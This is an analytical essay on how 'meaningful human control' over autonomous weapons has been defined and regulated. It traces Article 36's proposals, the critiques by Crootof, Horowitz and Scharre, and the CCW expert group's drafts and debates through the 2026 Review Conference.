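Article 36's *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* (2019), a web page that introduces the note, says that the approach does not require anyone to settle "what is human control?" beforehand. This helps in negotiations, because diplomats who cannot agree on the nature of control can still agree to limit the area in which a weapon operates, how long it operates and how many shots it fires. But the approach requires the area to be small enough for users to "fulfil their legal obligations", and governments disagree about what those obligations demand. The question of human control therefore comes up again, though in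 a narrower form that engineers and military lawyers can work on.

### Missile defence

Weapons that shoot down incoming missiles leave less time for human intervention than almost any other weapons in service. The operator of a C-RAM gun barely has time to veto a shot. If meaningful control required a person to approve or stop each shot, these systems would not meet the standard, and governments would be unlikely to sign a treaty that banned them.

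Article 36 (2024) proposed to regulate C-RAM, Israel's Iron Dome and the naval Aegis system without banning them. Their users can understand what will trigger them and can control where they operate and for how long, and the systems target weapons, not people. This reasoning does not depend on whether a weapon is defensive, so a government could not exempt a weapon that searches for vehicles across a province by saying that the province needed defending.

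The reasoning is good on place and target profile, since a ship or base is a known location and few civilian objects behave like an incoming rocket. It is weaker on time, because a base under regular bombardment may need its defences switched on for days. Article 36 noted in its 2015 remarks that acts of violence in defence legally count as attacks. A system that intercepts forty rockets in a week is therefore either carrying out one week-long attack or going from one attack to the next without a new human judgement, which Moyes said a machine must not do.

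One could reply that the judgement about the target does not go out of date, because a rocket heading for the base will be a lawful target on Friday if it was one on Monday. But the traffic in the line of fire does change. A person monitoring the airspace can switch the system off before an airliner arrives, even though nobody can recall a burst already fired. Article 36 was also fairly relaxed about letting a ship's gun stop automatically when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because something protected is likely to appear there in only a few ways. The *Target profiles* paper added the condition that this feature must not be used to justify leaving the gun running all the time or watching it less.

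If that reply works, a tolerable duration depends on how quickly the relevant facts change. They change slowly, or in ways that people can monitor, when the targets are missiles over a warship, but may change within minutes when the targets are lorries in a town. Missile defence would then remain acceptable, but no single time limit could suit both cases.

### How large is too large?

Article 36's 2024 submission would require users to "sufficiently limit" area and duration, but the organisation has never proposed a maximum for either. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the CCW's group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), lists limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements, also without giving figures.

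There is a decent case against numerical limits, because an area limit that was safe for Cairo would be needlessly strict in the desert or at sea. In *Target profiles*, Article 36 said that numerical limits on the number and scale of strikes would be "perhaps inevitably arbitrary", and preferred general principles for the time being.

But even an arbitrary numerical limit makes violations easier to identify. Speed limits are arbitrary, and drivers know when they are breaking them. Similarly, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain sensor-fused munitions from its ban only if each contains fewer than ten submunitions and meets other conditions. An inspector can count submunitions, even though ten doesn't mark the point at which a weapon becomes unsafe. If a rule instead requires commanders to know enough, a government that wants a weapon to search a province for a month can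 say that its commanders did, and outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise.

A treaty could combine the two approaches, with a general duty for all weapons and fixed ceilings for a few well-understood types, such as munitions that search for vehicles on land. Even without ceilings, users would have to choose numbers under the proposed rules. The 2019 note calls for them to set the number of strikes for each attack, and they could hardly limit the area and duration without choosing a boundary and a stopping time. Article 36's 2019 and 2024 proposals do not require armed forces to record these choices, but a record would let an investigator compare them afterwards with what the commander knew about the place.

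## Is the term too vague? The criticism, the replies and the Geneva drafts

Meaningful human control sets no fixed thresholds, and governments have called it vague for most of its history. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof quotes the report of the CCW's 2015 experts' meeting, which recorded that several states thought the concept "too vague, subjective and unclear".

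The complaint that the term is too vague covers three problems that need different answers. First, nobody has defined "meaningful". Second, people who use the phrase often don't say what the human is supposed to control. Third, states may all endorse the phrase but disagree about what it requires.

### An undefined adjective

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls "meaningful" an "inherently subjective concept" because people give different meanings to the same facts. Moyes replied in his 2016 paper for Article 36 that this criticism missed the point. States would still have to decide which elements of control they require if the word were "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary". He saw the word mainly as a signal that a definition is still needed. A year earlier, Article 36 had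 invited states that found the idea too vague to push for CCW sessions devoted to it.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a better adjective would help, but giving it means conceding that the phrase has no settled content. UNIDIR points out that this is common in IHL, whose treaties do not define "unnecessary suffering" or "indiscriminate effects".

One of Crootof's examples suggests the limits of such terms in a negotiation. Campaigners against anti-personnel landmines argued that the mines were already illegal, because the law forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not indiscriminate by nature. The general rule could not settle the argument, which ended for most states with a 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines by name. If meaningful human control works the same way,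 it will rule out the fire button and the robot that roams a country for a year, and states will argue about much of what falls between those two cases.

### Control over what?

UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that people were dropping "over individual attacks" from the end of Article 36's phrase. Some seemed to mean control over weapon systems, and others control over a weapon's "critical functions", such as selecting and attacking targets. UNIDIR thought each reading could be valid, but that users should say which one they meant.

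The choice matters for a weapon like the Brimstone missile in its radar mode. If the control must be over the weapon system, the Royal Air Force arguably has it, because its people program the missile and decide when to launch it. If the control must be over the critical functions, they don't have it, because the missile picks the vehicle. If it must be over the individual attack, the answer depends on what the commander knows about the search area. A government could therefore sincerely endorse "meaningful human control" without revealing whether it thinks Brimstone is acceptable.

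Article 36 itself was not always careful about this. On 15 April 2015 it told the experts' meeting that nobody should develop or use a weapon without demonstrating meaningful human control "over a weapon system". Two days later it asked for control over the operation of weapons systems, "and specifically over every individual attack". The statements are compatible, because a weapon that nobody can control will not be under control in any particular attack, but a delegate could easily have heard two different standards.

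People who accept the term "meaningful human control" may still disagree about whose control counts. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a squad sent into a building to kill enemy fighters in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). A senior commander decides the rules of engagement, a local commander authorises the mission, and each soldier decides whether to fire, perhaps in a fraction of a second. All of them exercise some control. Roff and Moyes addressed this a year later by tying control to the tactical level.

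Much of this problem comes from careless quotation, so it is the easiest of the three to fix. Restoring the missing words does not fix everything, because states can still stretch the meaning of "attack".

### Agreement on the words alone

Horowitz and Scharre raised a more serious worry in their paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They warned that without a clear definition, the phrase could appear to resolve the issues while becoming "an empty platitude".

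Crootof shows how this could happen by imagining three states that all accept the phrase. State X thinks it requires an informed human to approve each action the weapon takes. State Y thinks a human must be able to oversee the weapon and veto its actions. State Z thinks the original programming is control enough. These are the old positions of in, on and out of the loop, so the states would still disagree after adopting the new phrase. A real state might take State Z's view. Crootof cites an account of the 2014 experts' meeting in which an American delegate implied that humans would of course control autonomous weapons, because they are responsible for programming them.

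People also disagree about what kind of rule meaningful human control is. Horowitz and Scharre describe two groups. The first sees it as a way to ensure that weapons comply with existing law, and the second sees it as an additional legal requirement. If a future weapon could comply with the rules on distinction and proportionality without meaningful human control, the first group would allow it and the second would ban it. Moyes does not fit neatly into either group, because he thinks existing law already implies human control over each attack but does too little to protect it.

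Horowitz and Scharre tried to define the term by looking at how armed forces already use weapons. They concluded that control is meaningful if operators make informed, conscious decisions, have enough information to ensure their actions are lawful, and have effective control of the weapon through good design, testing and training. They rejected a stricter definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, which required "full contextual and situational awareness" and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that nobody has had full awareness of a target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown rock can't be recalled. They preferred Article 36's demand for "adequate" information.

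Crootof doubted that such definitions would end the argument, since states would go on to dispute what counts as "informed" or "sufficient". But she thought vagueness could be useful, because states find it easier to agree first that everyone has a right to life and argue later about abortion and capital punishment. She wanted only to stop interpretations that weaken existing protections. For example, she would reject a strict reading of "control" that favoured a commander's use of a crewed bomber over a precision-guided munition, if the bomber put both its crew and nearby civilians at greater risk.

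Her safeguard is sensible but does little to prevent empty agreement. It excludes readings that are too strict, but State Z could still treat its programming as sufficient as long as its weapons obeyed the existing rules.

Moyes defended the phrase as "a space for discussion and negotiation". That was reasonable in 2016, because negotiators need a topic and a placeholder does little harm while people are working to replace it. But the defence would fail if states wrote the phrase, or a synonym, into an agreement and left it undefined, so it depends on what the talks later produced.

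### Rival wordings

Governments have not treated the synonyms as interchangeable. The US directive of 2012 says that autonomous weapons must "be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This wording suits the United States. An "appropriate" level can be low when there is little time, as in missile defence. A commander can complete a "judgment" before launch, whereas "control" suggests some continuing influence over what happens. The requirement also applies to the weapon's design, so a weapon can meet it by allowing judgement, even if a particular commander exercises little or none.

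Horowitz and Scharre list the directive's specific requirements, which include realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, limits on operating time, and training. Campaigners could accept most of these requirements, but the United States decides for itself when it has done enough to meet them.

Britain promised in 2013 that weapons would always be under human control. By 2022 it was using the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", which gives it more latitude. "Involvement" is the weakest of the nouns used in this debate, because even an operator who just presses a button when a light comes on is involved.

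The word "meaningful" gives Article 36 a minimum that does not change with the circumstances. Moyes preferred it partly because it is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context. This preference is slightly at odds with his argument that any of the adjectives would leave the same question open. They all do, but "appropriate" also suggests that the answer will vary from case to case and that the user will decide it.

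The nouns probably matter more. In its 2014 briefing, which Horowitz and Scharre quote, Article 36 listed "human judgement" and "human involvement" among the terms for the same or similar concepts. That grouping was too loose, because a person can make an excellent judgement about an attack and have no means of acting on it. Twelve years later, diplomats in Geneva spent much of their time on the distinction between judgement and control.

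### What the drafts added

The GGE began working from a rolling text in 2024, and that November's draft called for "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By December 2025 the GGE had reversed the nouns, to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording omits "meaningful" and combines Britain's adjective, "context-appropriate", with the noun the United States preferred, "judgement", and the one Article 36 preferred, "control".

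Article 36 lost the word but kept a good deal of the substance. Under the December 2025 draft, states should ensure human judgement and control through measures that include the following:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements it can undertake by itself.
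- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or deactivate itself.
- It operates only within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The draft would also prohibit using a weapon whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires.

The list is much more specific than an adjective. State Z could not satisfy it just by pointing to its software, because it would also need a boundary, a human legal assessment and a way to end the operation. But the list is weakened by beginning with "should" and by the group's stipulation that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

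Article 36 had commented on the earlier draft before the March 2025 session. In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, it welcomed the limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and thought the text could be the basis for negotiating a treaty. But it found two large gaps. The draft did not engage strongly with the problems of weapons that target people, and it lacked a clear requirement that users understand the weapon and its potential effects in the context of use.

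The December 2025 draft partly covers the second gap, which the fire-button example illustrates. Under the draft, states would use testing and training to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects in different circumstances. This is a general duty of preparation, and it does not require the person ordering an attack to know enough about the weapon and the place to predict what will happen there.

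### Which word comes first

The GGE's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The July draft still had the four limits, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt it unchanged or strengthen it. But during the week, the chair suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The new version added that humans could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that the attack would comply with the law. It also dropped the limit on the number of engagements.

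The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records an afternoon of debate on these changes. Israel supported the new order, saying that the old phrase suggested a human must control the weapon continuously, when humans could also exercise judgement through design, planning and the decision to activate. Britain also agreed, saying that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep a weapon within the law, and that it is essential that the judgement be human.

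Pakistan objected that "human" no longer modified "control", so a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. It also disliked the word "provided", because a state that decided in good faith beforehand that an attack would be lawful would have met the requirement whether or not it could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway had a similar concern, because circumstances change and the law sometimes requires a commander to reassess an attack that has already begun.

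Ireland proposed that humans should keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore thought this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway answered that the proposal required only that, when the law calls for a judgement, someone be able to apply the result to the weapon.

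Norway was right that the two ideas differ. Its amendment stated explicitly that constant direct control was not necessary, and Pakistan accepted that. The remaining dispute was whether a careful decision before launch is always enough. Singapore's example shows that it may have to be enough for a weapon that fires within seconds, but the example is little help in judging a weapon that searches for vehicles all afternoon.

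Panama told the meeting that human control was neither new nor vague, because states had been discussing it in depth for more than ten years. Given what the other delegates were saying, it is hard to accept that states had agreed on what it meant. But the delegates knew what each version would oblige them to do and wanted different things, so by 2026 calling the concept vague had become partly a polite way of describing their disagreement.

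The same was true of the list of measures. The ICRC argued that states could not treat the measures as optional, since they were already as general as they could usefully be. For example, the measures set no maximum area or duration, and they reflected what armed forces already do. Israel wanted to introduce the list with "can include, where appropriate", and said that judgement and control were possible ways of complying with IHL, not a separate rule. Canada did not think the measures were cumulative obligations. In 2015, Horowitz and Scharre had described this same disagreement over whether human control is a requirement in its own right, and eleven years of talks had not resolved it.

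Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for the limit on the number of engagements to be reinstated. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered it, but valued the concrete guidance of stating it explicitly. This limit comes closest of the four to Moyes's demand for a new human judgement before each attack, because a weapon that reaches it has to stop until someone authorises it again.

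### What the experts adopted

The GGE adopted its report by consensus late on 4 September 2026, the last night. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it at a preparatory meeting the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a machine-made transcript of that meeting. In den Bosch said that the report requires control and human judgement, in the new word order, to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. He said that it also specifies how humans exercise them and includes related measures, which he did not list. It is therefore unclear from his summary whether the report keeps the limits on target types, duration and area, and whether it restores the limit on engagements.

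A provision on mission parameters was still in the text a few hours before adoption. In a United Nations transcript of the last day, Türkiye said that the provision does not prevent a weapon from acting by itself within parameters that a human has authorised. Türkiye also stated for the record that "control and human judgement" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

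Austria was disappointed and told the preparatory meeting that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It still considered the text a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached much the same conclusion.

Russia also welcomed the report. It called human control an important element in complying with IHL, and added that each state should decide on the specific forms and methods of that control. This is very nearly the empty agreement that Horowitz and Scharre feared, because a government can join a consensus on human control while reserving the right to decide what it is.

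Moyes defended the phrase as an opening for negotiation, and the outcome of the talks only partly supports that defence. They produced a list of things to limit, as he had hoped, but did not establish how strict the limits must be, and several governments denied that the measures were obligations.

### Two more years

The CCW's Review Conference had to make the next decision. It met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ran over into the morning of Saturday 21 November. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that most states wanted a legally binding agreement, while the United States and Russia were reluctant. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

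The experts have until 2028 to write the instrument. The conference left it to them to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Since the experts also work by consensus, any state that objects to binding rules can block a recommendation for them.
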